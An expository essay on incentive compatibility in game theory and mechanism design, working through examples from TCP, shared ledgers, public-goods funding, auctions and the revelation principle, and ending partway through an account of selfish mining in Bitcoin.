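# Incentive compatibility as a Nash equilibrium, and the assumptions it rests on

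## Protocols, strategies and Nash equilibrium

A protocol is a rule for what each participant in a joint activity should do in every situation it may face. The word is used most often for computers, which follow protocols to share a congested internet line, pass on other people's traffic, or agree on the next entry in a record that many machines keep together. The machines usually belong to different people, and nobody can force them all to comply. Whether they will comply anyway is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One common test is whether any participant could do better by departing from the protocol while everyone else follows it. If none could, then "everyone follows" is a Nash equilibrium, and the protocol is incentive compatible.

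Computer scientists long sorted machines into correct ones, which run the assigned program, and faulty ones, which might do anything. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, argued that this division breaks down for services without a central authority, such as internet routing, file distribution and cooperative backup. They designed a backup service for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory who store copies of one another's files. A machine in such a scheme may depart from the protocol because it is broken, or because its owner wants the backups without giving up the disk space. Clement, Napper and colleagues (2006), in *BAR Games*, point out that a selfish departure may only require downloading software from a website, so a designer has no good reason to assume that only a few people will do it. They therefore describe a protocol as "only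 a suggested strategy for each player to follow".

The older assumption that participants obey the protocol is still standard. Salevemula and Pai (2025), in *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents using Games*, study networks in which the computers must select a group from among themselves so that no two members are neighbours and no other computer could join without breaking this rule. Standard methods rely on each computer drawing random numbers honestly, but an owner who benefits from having their computer selected has a reason to cheat. Better programming does not remove the problem. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, observe that an engineer can prove that a program matches its specification and still not know whether a participant with a choice would run it.

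### Strategy, payoff, best response, equilibrium

A strategy is a plan that specifies what a participant will do at every point where it has a choice, including points that may never arise. We number the participants 1 to $n$ and write $s_i$ for the strategy of participant $i$, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ for a list of one strategy per participant, and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$.

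A protocol is then one strategy among many. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024), for instance, the prescribed protocol is one element $\tau$ of a set $T$, and the other elements are possible deviations. Following the protocol exactly is called the follow-the-protocol strategy, or honest play. "Honest" is a technical term here and has little to do with truthfulness. In *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols*, Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor count anyone who stops halfway through a protocol as dishonest, and they let a dishonest participant do anything physically and logically possible in its environment.

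A payoff, also called utility, is a number that ranks outcomes for a participant. The payoff to $i$ when everyone plays according to $s$ is $u_i(s)$. Clement and colleagues calculate it as benefit minus cost, where the costs come mostly from sending messages. Payoffs need not be money, and they need not be selfish. *Games in Normal Form* (2008), a textbook chapter, explains that a person's payoff can include good things happening to others. When chance plays a part, the relevant number is the expected payoff, the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling all of one participant's payoffs, or adding 100 to each, changes none of its choices. Adding up different people's payoffs therefore has no clear meaning.

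A best response is a strategy that gives a participant the highest payoff, given what the others do. In symbols, $s_i^*$ is a best response to $s_{-i}$ if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every strategy } s_i \text{ open to } i.$$

There may be several, if they tie.

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each participant, in which each is a best response to the others. The definition goes back to John Nash, who wrote in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that each player's strategy is "optimal against those of the others". Holt and Roth explain in *The Nash equilibrium* (2004) that if all the players announced their strategies at the same time, nobody would want to reconsider. The definition covers only one participant changing strategy at a time, so several participants might still gain by changing together.

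A strategy is pure if it uses no randomness, and mixed if the participant randomises between pure strategies. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, though it may involve mixed strategies. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off, and weak if some participant could switch strategies alone without loss.

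A protocol can easily fail the test, as *Games in Normal Form* shows with TCP, the protocol that governs most internet traffic. A correct version of TCP slows down for a while when a line is congested, and a defective version does not. Suppose only two people use the network. If both run the correct version, each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective version, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If they run different versions, the user of the defective one has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. Each user is therefore better off with the defective version whichever version the other runs. The only equilibrium is for both to run it, which gives each a delay of 3 milliseconds instead of 1. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

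### Ten participants and a shared record

In the TCP game, everyone following the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium. In other games, universal compliance and universal non-compliance can both be equilibria.

Ten participants keep a shared record, such as a ledger of who owns what. Following the protocol costs a participant 1, for computing, storage and messages. If at least eight participants follow it, the record works and each follower receives 3. If fewer than eight do, the followers receive nothing and still lose the 1 they spent. Anyone who does not follow the protocol always gets 0.

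A participant's best choice depends on how many of the other nine follow the protocol. Reaching eight requires the participant and seven others to follow it.

| How many of the other nine follow | Payoff from following | Payoff from not following | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 6 | −1 | 0 | do not follow |
| 7 to 9 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | follow |

If all ten follow the protocol, each nets 2. A participant who alone stopped would get 0, so nobody has a reason to stop, and this is an equilibrium. If nobody follows it, everyone gets 0. A participant who alone started would pay 1 and end up with −1, so this is also an equilibrium. Both are strict.

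The only pure equilibria are the two extremes, where everyone follows the protocol or no one does. With one to seven followers, the record fails, and each follower would do better to stop following and save the cost. With eight or nine, the record works, and anyone who stays out gets 0 but could get 2 by following.

(Mixed strategies add more equilibria. In one of them, every participant follows with a probability of about 0.65, which is the value at which the others are just likely enough to reach seven, one chance in three, for following and not following to pay the same on average. The record then works only about one time in four, and everyone's expected payoff is 0.)

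The example is artificial, but *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) analyses a closely related game, in which a committee decides which blocks, or batches of new entries, to add to a blockchain. In each round one member proposes a block. The others can check whether it is valid, at a cost, and can vote for it, at a smaller cost. The block is added if it gets enough votes, and only members who voted for it receive the reward. If an invalid block is added, every rational member (one that maximises its expected payoff) suffers a loss larger than the reward. Some members are Byzantine, meaning that they may do anything, but in this model they propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones.

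Suppose a committee has too few Byzantine members to pass a block on their own, but enough rational members to do so. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues proved that there is then an equilibrium in which no rational member ever checks or votes, and the committee never accepts a block. The reasoning is the same as with the ten participants. A member who expects no other votes for a valid block would pay to send a message, and the block would still fail. The theorem's conditions imply that most members are rational, so a rational majority does not guarantee that the committee will keep adding blocks.

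They also found an equilibrium in which the committee accepts valid blocks and rejects invalid ones, provided that the reward is large enough relative to the costs and that accepting an invalid block does enough harm to members. In this equilibrium some members vote without checking the block, although the protocol requires every member to check. Suppose a committee of ten has two Byzantine members and a threshold of seven votes. In the first round, any rational members among the last four in the order vote without checking. An invalid block can then collect at most six votes, two from the Byzantine members and four from members who didn't check, which is one short of the threshold. The rational members earlier in the order do check, because one more unchecked vote could let the block through. Showing that the system works in equilibrium therefore does not show that it is an equilibrium for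 everyone to follow the protocol.

### Why a designer looks for an equilibrium

A designer who could give orders could have everyone carry out the best plan, whether or not it was an equilibrium, but a designer who can only publish a protocol is in the position of an adviser. Holt and Roth explain why an adviser should recommend an equilibrium. If the advice to a whole group is not an equilibrium, at least one person would do better to do something different when everyone else follows it.

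In the ten-participant example, eight followers are enough, and paying eight costs 24 while paying ten costs 30. Whoever funds the rewards might therefore advise participants 1 to 8 to follow the protocol and 9 and 10 to stay out. But if the first eight take the advice, 9 and 10 would each gain 2 by ignoring theirs, and the funder would end up paying all ten. If everyone is advised to follow, no participant gains by being the only one to ignore the advice.

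Holt and Roth also describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement. No court or police force has to hold the parties to it, because each one wants to keep its part if the others keep theirs. Katz, in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, describes a corresponding change in how cryptographers think about protocols. They traditionally assumed that some parties follow the protocol faithfully, and protected them against malicious ones. On the game-theoretic view, nobody can be relied on to follow the protocol unless it is in their own interest, but the protocol doesn't have to withstand behaviour that serves no one's interest.

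Often the designer can change the game so that following the protocol becomes an equilibrium. Jamroga and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to sign a contract remotely. For each of them, getting the other's signature without giving their own is worth 3, a completed exchange 2, no exchange 1, and giving a signature without getting one 0. In the naive protocol, Alice sends her signature and Bob replies with his. But once Bob has Alice's signature, he gets 3 by stopping and only 2 by replying. Alice can foresee this, so the only pure equilibrium is for both to stop, which gives them 1 each. A trusted third party can change this by collecting the signatures and releasing them only when it has both. If Alice signs, Bob now gets 2 by signing and 1 by stopping. The same is true for Alice if Bob signs, so both signing is an equilibrium.

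The third party creates a good equilibrium but does not remove the bad one, where both stop. If Bob is not going to sign, Alice gets 1 whatever she does, so she has no reason to sign either.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone because the definition compares a participant's payoff only with what it could get by changing its own strategy alone. In the example with ten participants, each gets 2 under "everyone follows" and 0 under "nobody follows". The first outcome Pareto dominates the second, meaning that at least one participant is better off and none is worse off. This comparison does not require adding payoffs across participants, so it holds even though the payoff scales are arbitrary.

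Bad equilibria also differ in how easily players can leave them. One of Nash's own examples is a game for two players with two strategies each. Each player gets 1 if both choose their first strategy, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second strategy is an equilibrium, but a weak one, since either player could switch without losing anything, and Nash labelled it an example of instability. The contract with the third party is similar, since Alice loses nothing by signing alone. The ten participants have a harder time leaving theirs. Each one who follows the protocol loses 1 whether or not the record works, so anyone who starts following alone ends up worse off, and so do seven who start together. At least eight must start together to gain from it.

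*Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024) describes a game with two Nash equilibria, one in which the protocol is secure and one in which it is insecure. Attackers would try to steer play towards the insecure one, and a proof that honest play is an equilibrium does not rule this out. Aiyer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all rational participants will follow a protocol that provides a Nash equilibrium. For the ten participants, this assumption, rather than anything in their payoffs, selects the outcome where each nets 2.

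## The definition of incentive compatibility

Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term "incentive compatibility" in a 1972 paper. He worked in what became mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), much of the earlier work dealt with the costs of communication and computation and set people's motives aside. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, calls the 1972 paper the pivotal moment because it raised the question of why people would share what they know.

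### Truth-telling in the Lindahl scheme

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, explained incentive compatibility with Erik Lindahl's scheme for funding public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they have paid. Lindahl proposed that each person should pay according to what a little more of the good is worth to them. In the 1950s Paul Samuelson objected that people could gain by understating that value.

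Two neighbours with a shared tennis court illustrate the objection. Floodlights cost $8 an hour. To each neighbour, $g$ hours of light a week are worth $10g - g^2/2$ dollars, so a little more light is worth $10 - g$ dollars an hour. Under the Lindahl scheme, each reports this value, the lights run for the number of hours at which the two reports add up to $8, and each pays their own reported value per hour. If both tell the truth, they get 6 hours of light and each pays $4 an hour. Each receives light worth $42 for $24, a gain of $18.

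Suppose one of them reports $6 - g$ instead. The reports now add up to $8 at 4 hours, so the liar pays $2 an hour, or $8 in total, for light worth $32. The honest neighbour pays $6 an hour and gains $8. The lie raises the liar's gain from $18 to $24 and cuts the neighbours' combined gain from $36 to $32.

Hurwicz formalizes the scheme as a game in which each player's strategy is a statement, true or false, about their own preferences. Samuelson's objection is then that truth-telling by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium of the Lindahl game.

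Samuelson also conjectured that every decentralised scheme for public goods would have the same problem. Hurwicz thinks this depends on what counts as decentralised. In the simplest version of a scheme by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard (1977), each participant names a number within set limits, and the number need not reveal anything about them. With three or more participants, the scheme's Nash equilibria are Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Hurwicz later designed games of this kind whose equilibria give exactly the Lindahl outcomes, which cannot be reached by telling people to report their preferences and then charging them based on the reports.

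### The definition for protocols

A designer might give instructions other than "report your true preferences", and the same test applies to them. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras (2019), in *PREStO*, state the test for the protocols that blockchain participants use to agree on new entries. In their model, a strategy assigns an action to every state of the system. The state includes the blocks each participant has seen, the block each is building on, pending transactions, and resources such as computing power.

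Let $d$ be the follow-the-protocol strategy and $D$ the list in which everyone uses $d$. Let $D_{i,s}$ be the same list except that participant $i$ uses $s$. Write $v_i(D, x_0)$ for the long-run average payoff that $i$ can expect under $D$ when the system starts in state $x_0$. The protocol is incentive compatible if

$$v_i(D, x_0) \ge v_i(D_{i,s}, x_0) \quad \text{for every participant } i, \text{ every strategy } s \text{ and every starting state } x_0.$$

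The inequality must hold for every participant, so it fails if even one can profit by deviating. The ten participants with the shared record are all alike, so checking one is enough. Participants in a real network differ in size, and size can matter. Leonardos and colleagues report that Bitcoin's protocol is an equilibrium only if no potential deviator has too much of the computing power.

"Every strategy" covers a great deal. A participant with three possible actions in each of 20 states has $3^{20}$ strategies, or about 3.5 billion. Some of them follow the protocol almost everywhere and depart from it in one rare state. A designer who has shown that five known tricks don't pay has checked five strategies. (There is no need to check the rest one by one. Since everyone else's behaviour is fixed, finding the best deviation is a decision problem for one person, and standard methods can often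 solve it.)

The condition on starting states means that following the protocol must still be in a participant's interest from an awkward starting point, such as after a network failure that has left two conflicting versions of the ledger. Its literal wording also covers states in which one participant owns most of the computing power, where Bitcoin would fail. A proof that Bitcoin is incentive compatible therefore has to limit the starting states, for instance by capping the largest share of computing power.

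Using a long-run average as the payoff also hides one-off gains. Suppose honest play earns 2 a day, and a participant can steal 1,000 once and then go back to earning 2 a day. The theft's effect on the daily average shrinks to zero as the period grows, so the inequality holds, although most people would take the 1,000. A designer who worries about one-off thefts needs a different payoff, such as a total over a fixed period.

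### What the definition does not cover

A protocol can pass the test and still have other equilibria. In the ten-participant example, "nobody follows" is an equilibrium too. Bitcoin has many symmetric equilibria, in which all participants use the same strategy. Leonardos and colleagues explain the success of the default one with a focal-point argument, in which people settle on the option that stands out because they expect others to do the same. Economists have found infinitely many equilibria in the double auction, where a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some of these equilibria do as well as any mechanism could, while others produce no gains. Designing rules that have only good equilibria is a separate task, known as the implementation problem, and Eric Maskin gave the first general solution in 1977.

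The test also does not measure whether the protocol is good. If a designer published the defective version of TCP as the official one, it would pass, because everyone running it is an equilibrium. Both users would still face longer delays than with the correct version. Leonardos and colleagues treat optimality and stability as separate properties for this reason.

Like any Nash condition, the inequality does not rule out joint deviations. On both sides of it, everyone other than $i$ follows the protocol from the starting state onward, even if that state resulted from someone's past misconduct. The protocol is therefore still incentive compatible even though a fifth participant would lose 1 by carrying on after four of the ten had stopped for good.

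### A payment scheme that fails the test

In the original example, only participants who follow the protocol receive the reward. Suppose instead that the funder cannot tell who followed it, and so pays all ten participants 3 whenever the record works. Following still costs 1, and the record still needs eight followers.

| How many of the other nine follow | Payoff from following | Payoff from not following | Best response |
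| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 6 | −1 | 0 | do not follow |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | follow |
| 8 or 9 | 2 | 3 | do not follow |

If all ten participants follow the protocol, each nets 2. If only one stops, that participant nets 3, because nine followers are enough to keep the record working. The protocol is therefore not incentive compatible.

The record can still work in equilibrium. If exactly eight participants follow, each is indispensable and would drop from 2 to 0 by stopping. The other two get 3 and would drop to 2 by joining. There are 45 ways to choose eight participants out of ten, so there are 45 such equilibria, plus the one in which nobody follows.

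The funder could pick one of the 45 and publish it as the protocol, with participants 1 to 8 working and 9 and 10 resting. That protocol is incentive compatible. The same advice failed when the funder paid only those who worked, because 9 and 10 wanted to earn the reward too. Incentive compatibility therefore depends on the payments as well as the instructions. However, with only eight participants working, the record can't survive any breakdowns, whereas it could survive two if all ten worked.

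### Strict and approximate versions

The inequality allows ties. The strict version replaces $\ge$ with $>$, and the ten participants meet it under the original payments.

In larger protocols, a workable strict version of the definition has to disregard some differences between strategies. Two strategies may differ only in how they respond to a message that nobody sends as long as everyone follows the protocol. They then produce identical behaviour and payoffs, so neither can be strictly better.

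Other researchers relax the inequality instead. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2022), in *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance*, use the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain more than a fixed amount ε by deviating alone:

$$U_i(S_i^*, S_{-i}^*) \ge U_i(S_i, S_{-i}^*) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every participant } i \text{ and every strategy } S_i.$$

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary Nash condition. When the funder pays all ten participants, a lone deviator gains 1, so "everyone follows" is an ε-equilibrium exactly when ε is at least 1. Whether 1 is small depends on the units, since multiplying all payoffs by 100 raises the gain to 100.

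Karakostas and colleagues apply the idea to blockchains that divide a fixed sum among participants in proportion to their resources, provided that someone produces at least one block. Deviating can increase a participant's reward only in the rare case where nobody would otherwise have produced a block, so ε is the probability of that case times the largest participant's reward. If the rewards total 1,000,000, the largest share is 20% and the probability is one in a million, ε is 0.2. This calculation leaves out the cost of taking part, and an approximate equilibrium is reassuring only if participants ignore gains smaller than ε.

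### Four grades of incentive compatibility

Participants often have private information, such as what an object is worth to them or what it costs them to run a computer. Four grades of incentive compatibility differ in what a participant has to assume about the others.

| Grade | Playing one's part is a best response | What a participant has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant-strategy | whatever the others do | nothing about the others |
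| Ex post | whatever the others' private information is, if they play their part | that the others play their part |
| Bayesian | on average over the others' private information, if they play their part | that the others play their part, and how likely each possibility is |
| Plain Nash | in the known circumstances, if the others play their part | that the others play their part, and what the circumstances are |

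The standard example of dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is the second-price auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. We can compare three possible bids by a bidder who values the object at $100.

| Highest bid by anyone else | Gain from bidding $80 | Gain from bidding $100 | Gain from bidding $120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
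| $90 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | 0 | 0 | −$10 |

A bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay if they do. Bidding below their true value can lose them an auction they would have profited from winning, and bidding above it can make them pay more than the item is worth to them. Bidding their true value is never worse than bidding higher or lower, so they don't need to guess what the others will do.

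Even this grade of incentive compatibility does not guarantee a single equilibrium. Suppose the object is worth $100 to Ann and $150 to Bob. If Ann bids $200 and Bob bids nothing, Ann wins for free, and Bob could win only by paying $200. Neither gains by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium, even though the object goes to the person who values it less.

Dominant strategies can also solve part of Samuelson's problem. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed how to make honesty a dominant strategy in decisions such as whether to build a bridge. The group builds the bridge if the reported values add up to more than its cost, and each person pays the cost minus the sum of everyone else's reports. Suppose the bridge costs $90 and is worth $50, $40 and $30 to three people. If they report honestly, they pay $20, $10 and nothing. Each person's gain from the bridge is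 their true value plus the others' reports minus the cost. An honest report gets the bridge built exactly when this gain is positive, so nobody can do better by lying. But the payments total only $30, which leaves $60 of the cost uncovered.

Shortfalls like this are one reason for using weaker grades of incentive compatibility. Another is a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If people may have any preferences over three or more alternatives, all of which can win, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone only under a dictatorship, where the same person always gets their favourite.

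To illustrate the ex post grade, suppose the ten participants face the original payments, and following costs each of them between 0.5 and 2, an amount only that participant knows. If the others follow, a participant nets at least 1 by following and nothing by staying out, whatever the others' costs are. So "everyone follows" is an ex post equilibrium. Following is not a dominant strategy, because a participant who follows loses money when fewer than seven others follow.

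For truth-telling, the distinction between Nash and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility can disappear. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, consider schemes in which people report their preferences. Suppose that honesty is a Nash equilibrium whatever everyone's true preferences are. Any list of reports that people other than Ann might make is true in some possible case, and in that case honesty is Ann's best response to it. Ann's preferences do not depend on the others' preferences, so honesty is also her best response to the same list when it is false. Honesty is therefore her best response to every list, which makes it a dominant strategy.

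The result helps reconcile two accounts of what Hurwicz meant. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes his 1972 concept as honesty in dominant strategies, while Hurwicz's own lecture describes the Lindahl failure in terms of Nash equilibrium. If honesty has to be an equilibrium for every set of preferences, the dominant-strategy and Nash requirements are the same. The argument does not extend to the ten participants, because no honest participant, at any cost level in the range, would refuse to follow the protocol.

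Myerson illustrates Bayesian incentive compatibility with the sale of an object worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows their own value and considers the other's two possible values equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the midpoint. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of $0 who also reports honestly gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. If that seller claims $80 instead, they make no sale to a low-value buyer but get $90 from a high-value one, an average of $45, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

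Myerson then changes the plan to make lying less attractive. When only one party is eager to trade (a $0 seller or a $100 buyer), the mediator recommends a sale only five times out of six, at a price that gives the eager party $20. Two eager parties always trade at $50. An honest $0 seller now expects half of $16.67 plus half of $50, or $33.33. A $0 seller who lies expects half of five-sixths of $80, which is also $33.33. The plan is incentive compatible only because honesty earns exactly as much as lying, and one time in twelve it prevents a sale that would have benefited someone.

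The plan is not ex post incentive compatible. If the seller could find out, before reporting, that the buyer had reported $100, the seller would get $50 by being honest and $66.67 by lying. The mediator therefore has to keep the reports confidential.

### Honesty, obedience and the revelation principle

In Myerson's general account, people first report their private information to a mediator in confidence, and the mediator then recommends an action to each of them. They can deviate by lying to the mediator or by ignoring the recommendation. In economics, the problem of getting honest reports is called adverse selection, and the problem of getting people to carry out actions that others can't observe is called moral hazard. Myerson calls a plan incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest and obedient.

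This connects Hurwicz's question about truth-telling with the question of whether participants will follow a protocol, since protocols often require participants both to report information truthfully and to take certain actions. In a shared backup service, for example, a computer's owner might have to report truthfully how much disk space is free and then keep other people's files there.

The revelation principle is that every equilibrium of every institution has an equivalent plan in which honesty and obedience are an equilibrium. Suppose two people bid in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, and each one's value for the object is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. In equilibrium both bid half their value, so nobody bids what the object is worth to them. Now suppose a mediator asks each person for their value and bids half of it for them. Someone who values the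 object at $80 but reports $60 gets a bid of $30 instead of $40. They could have bid $30 in the original auction, but $40 was better for them, so lying to the mediator can't gain them anything.

The general proof works the same way. The mediator takes the honest reports, works out the messages people would have sent in the original equilibrium, applies the original rules, and recommends the actions they would have taken. Anyone who could gain by deceiving or disobeying this mediator could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original institution, which contradicts the assumption that everyone's strategies there formed an equilibrium.

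The revelation principle lets researchers prove that no set of rules can achieve certain goals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer's and a seller's private values can lie anywhere in the same range, no incentive-compatible plan with voluntary participation brings about every sale that would benefit both. By the principle, no other bargaining procedure can do so either, with or without a mediator.

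The revelation principle is less helpful for building actual schemes. A network without a central authority may have nobody to act as a trustworthy mediator. The honest version of a scheme may also have equilibria that the original lacked. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a case in which telling the truth and telling a particular lie are both dominant strategies for each of two people. If both lie, the result is worse for one of them and better for neither. They add that people with nothing to gain from lying might reasonably be expected to tell the truth.

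(Hurwicz's later games, which reach Lindahl outcomes without truthful reports, might look like a counterexample. But in a Nash equilibrium of those games, each person's best message depends on everyone's preferences. An honest version would have to ask participants what they know about one another, and a scheme that asks each person only about themselves does not do that.)

### Compliance

The Nash condition treats all departures from a protocol alike, whether a participant forges entries or runs a harmless variant of the software. Karakostas and colleagues propose a weaker test, compliance, which covers only acts that the designer forbids and that an honest participant never does. The analysis begins with everyone following the protocol. If a participant can gain more than ε by deviating, it switches to its best response. Another participant may then respond to the new situation, and so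 on. The protocol is compliant if no such chain of best responses leads anyone to commit a forbidden act.

In the example with ten participants, suppose the funder pays all of them and ε is below 1. One participant stops and gets 3 instead of 2, and a second then stops for the same reason. The remaining eight are all indispensable, so no one else stops. This process can lead to 56 situations: one with ten participants following the protocol, ten with nine and 45 with eight. The protocol is compliant if the forbidden act is forging an entry and forging never pays better than stopping, but not if the forbidden act is stopping.

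Karakostas and colleagues found a similar split in proof-of-stake blockchains, where a participant's right to add blocks depends on how much of the currency it holds. Some of these systems are compliant if the forbidden act is publishing conflicting blocks, but not if it is abstaining. When rewards depend only on holdings, participants who abstain still receive them, so the system is compliant if the costs of taking part are negligible but may not be if those costs are significant.

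A protocol is an ε-Nash equilibrium if and only if it is compliant for every choice of forbidden acts. If "everyone follows" is an ε-equilibrium, no chain of best responses can begin. If it isn't, the designer can forbid all departures, and the first step of some chain breaks that rule. For any single choice of forbidden acts, compliance is a weaker condition than equilibrium, and if the designer forbids nothing, every protocol is compliant. The test's value therefore depends on which acts the designer forbids. When a protocol fails, the designer learns which act needs a penalty.

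### What the inequality takes for granted

Leonardos and colleagues acknowledge that their definition relies on assumptions that do not always hold in practice, but defend it as an "essential first step". The assumptions correspond to parts of the inequality.

The inequality compares the protocol only with strategies in a given set, built from the actions the protocol allows. Hurwicz objects that people can also make illegal moves, and a strategy outside the set could be profitable even if the inequality holds. In both lists, $D$ and $D_{i,s}$, everyone except $i$ follows the protocol, so the inequality gives $i$ a reason to follow it only if $i$ expects the others to do so. Even then, $i$ will act on that reason only if $i$ is rational. The designer also has to know the payoff $v_i$. If someone outside the system is paying $i$ to disrupt the record, the designer may have proved the inequality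 for the wrong payoffs.

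## The set of possible moves: Hurwicz on illegal strategies, and selfish mining in Bitcoin

Hurwicz stated his objection about illegal moves in general terms in his Nobel lecture. Bitcoin provides a concrete case, because its protocol was reputed to be incentive compatible until two researchers examined a simple move that earlier analysis had left out.

### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz rejected the idea that a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing. That idea assumes that players consider only the strategies the rules allow, and that some machinery will make the promised outcomes happen.

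In Hurwicz's terms, the rules of a game consist of the strategies each player may use and an outcome function, which gives the physical result of each combination of strategies. He calls the strategies that the rules allow "legal" and all other feasible strategies "illegal". The legal game contains only legal strategies, while the true game also includes the illegal ones and what actually happens when someone uses them. The designer wants people to play the legal game, but they can choose any strategy in the true game.

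An equilibrium of the legal game may not be an equilibrium of the true game. In the example of the ten participants with the shared record, under the original payments, each nets 2 if everyone follows the protocol. If a participant can also fake the evidence of having followed it, the faker collects the reward of 3 without paying the cost of 1, because the other nine are enough to keep the record working. Faking then nets 3 instead of 2, so "everyone follows" is no longer an equilibrium.

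Hurwicz says that enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. Suppose inspectors catch one faker in ten and fine them but let them keep the reward. Faking then yields 3 minus a tenth of the fine on average, while following the rules yields 2, so the fine must be more than 10 to make following better.

A strong version of this condition would require every illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thought this was too much to ask, because a normally law-abiding person may not benefit from obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. A shopkeeper who pays all their taxes, for instance, may go out of business if every competitor evades theirs. He preferred a weaker condition, under which enforcement can coexist with a second, lawless equilibrium.

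The other assumption is that the promised outcomes will be delivered. A law that creates a pension scheme specifies who should receive how much, but somebody still has to check the claims, collect the money and pay it out. Hurwicz calls all of this implementation, a broader sense of the word than the one economists use for designing rules with only good equilibria. The ten participants also depend on the funder to pay. If they believe it will do so with probability $q$, following the protocol has an expected payoff of $3q - 1$ when everyone else follows, so they would do better to stay out if $q$ is below one third.

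The people who implement and enforce the rules are also players, with illegal moves of their own. Hurwicz took his title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guardians. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and Hurwicz suggested several ways to avoid this. Some officials have ethical standards that rule out corruption. Voters can remove officials who tolerate it. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the first watching both the treasure and the third guard. He did not think enforcement was always possible, and gave Prohibition as an example of a law that was never enforced effectively.

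Many protocols rely on participants to check one another's work, somewhat like the circle of guards. These checks only help against misconduct that other participants can see.

### Bitcoin mining and the early belief

In Bitcoin's ledger, each block of transactions refers to the block before it, forming a chain. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by trying numbers until one solves a puzzle. A miner with 10% of the network's computing power therefore finds about 10% of the blocks. The miner that finds a block receives new bitcoins and transaction fees if the block ends up in the chain that everyone accepts. Sometimes two miners extend the same block at almost the same time, and the chain splits into two branches. Miners following the protocol publish every block immediately, build on the longest chain they know of and, if there is a tie, build on the branch they heard of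 first. Blocks on the losing branch earn nothing. After every 2,016 blocks, the network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that a new block appears about every ten minutes.

A small miner could wait years to find a block, so most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Wijewardhana, Vidanagamachchi and Arachchilage (2024), in *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains*, put the share of mining done in pools at more than 90%. A pool with a central coordinator can act as a single participant, so the Nash condition applies to it as it would to one large miner.

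The early view was that a pool with less than half of the computing power could not earn more than its fair share by deviating from the protocol. In 2013, Joshua Kroll, Ian Davey and Edward Felten supported part of this view by showing that always extending the longest chain is a Nash equilibrium. But their model did not allow miners to withhold blocks, as Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar point out in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015).

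Withholding a block means finding it and not telling anyone. The protocol forbids this, but the rule is unenforceable because only the finder knows when they found the block. A late block is just as valid as one published on time. Eyal and Sirer's *Majority is not Enough* (2013) adds that a pool could hide a pattern of withholding by publishing its blocks from different internet and payment addresses. In Hurwicz's terms, withholding is an illegal strategy, but nobody had designed the true game to make it unattractive.

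### Selfish mining, state by state

Eyal and Sirer worked out how a pool could profit from withholding blocks, a strategy they called selfish mining. The pool keeps its new blocks secret and builds on them, while the other miners waste effort extending a chain that the pool will later overtake. The pool's next move depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret chain is ahead of the public one. Everyone else follows the protocol.

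When the pool has no lead, it mines on the public chain like everyone else. If another miner finds a block, the pool accepts it and mines on top of it. If the pool finds one, it keeps the block secret and has a lead of one.

The pool can lose a block only when its lead is one. If the pool finds another block, its lead grows to two. If another miner finds one, the pool immediately publishes its secret block, creating two public branches of equal length. The pool mines on its own branch. The others mine on whichever branch they heard of first, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of their computing power that mines on the pool's branch. The next block settles the tie. If the pool finds it, the pool earns two blocks. If another miner finds it on the pool's branch, each side earns one. If another miner finds it on the rival branch, the others earn two and the pool earns nothing.

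If the pool is two blocks ahead when another miner finds a block, it publishes both of its blocks, and everyone switches to its longer chain. If it is three or more ahead, it publishes one block each time another miner finds one. Its lead falls by one but stays at two or more, so the other miner's block is certain to be discarded.

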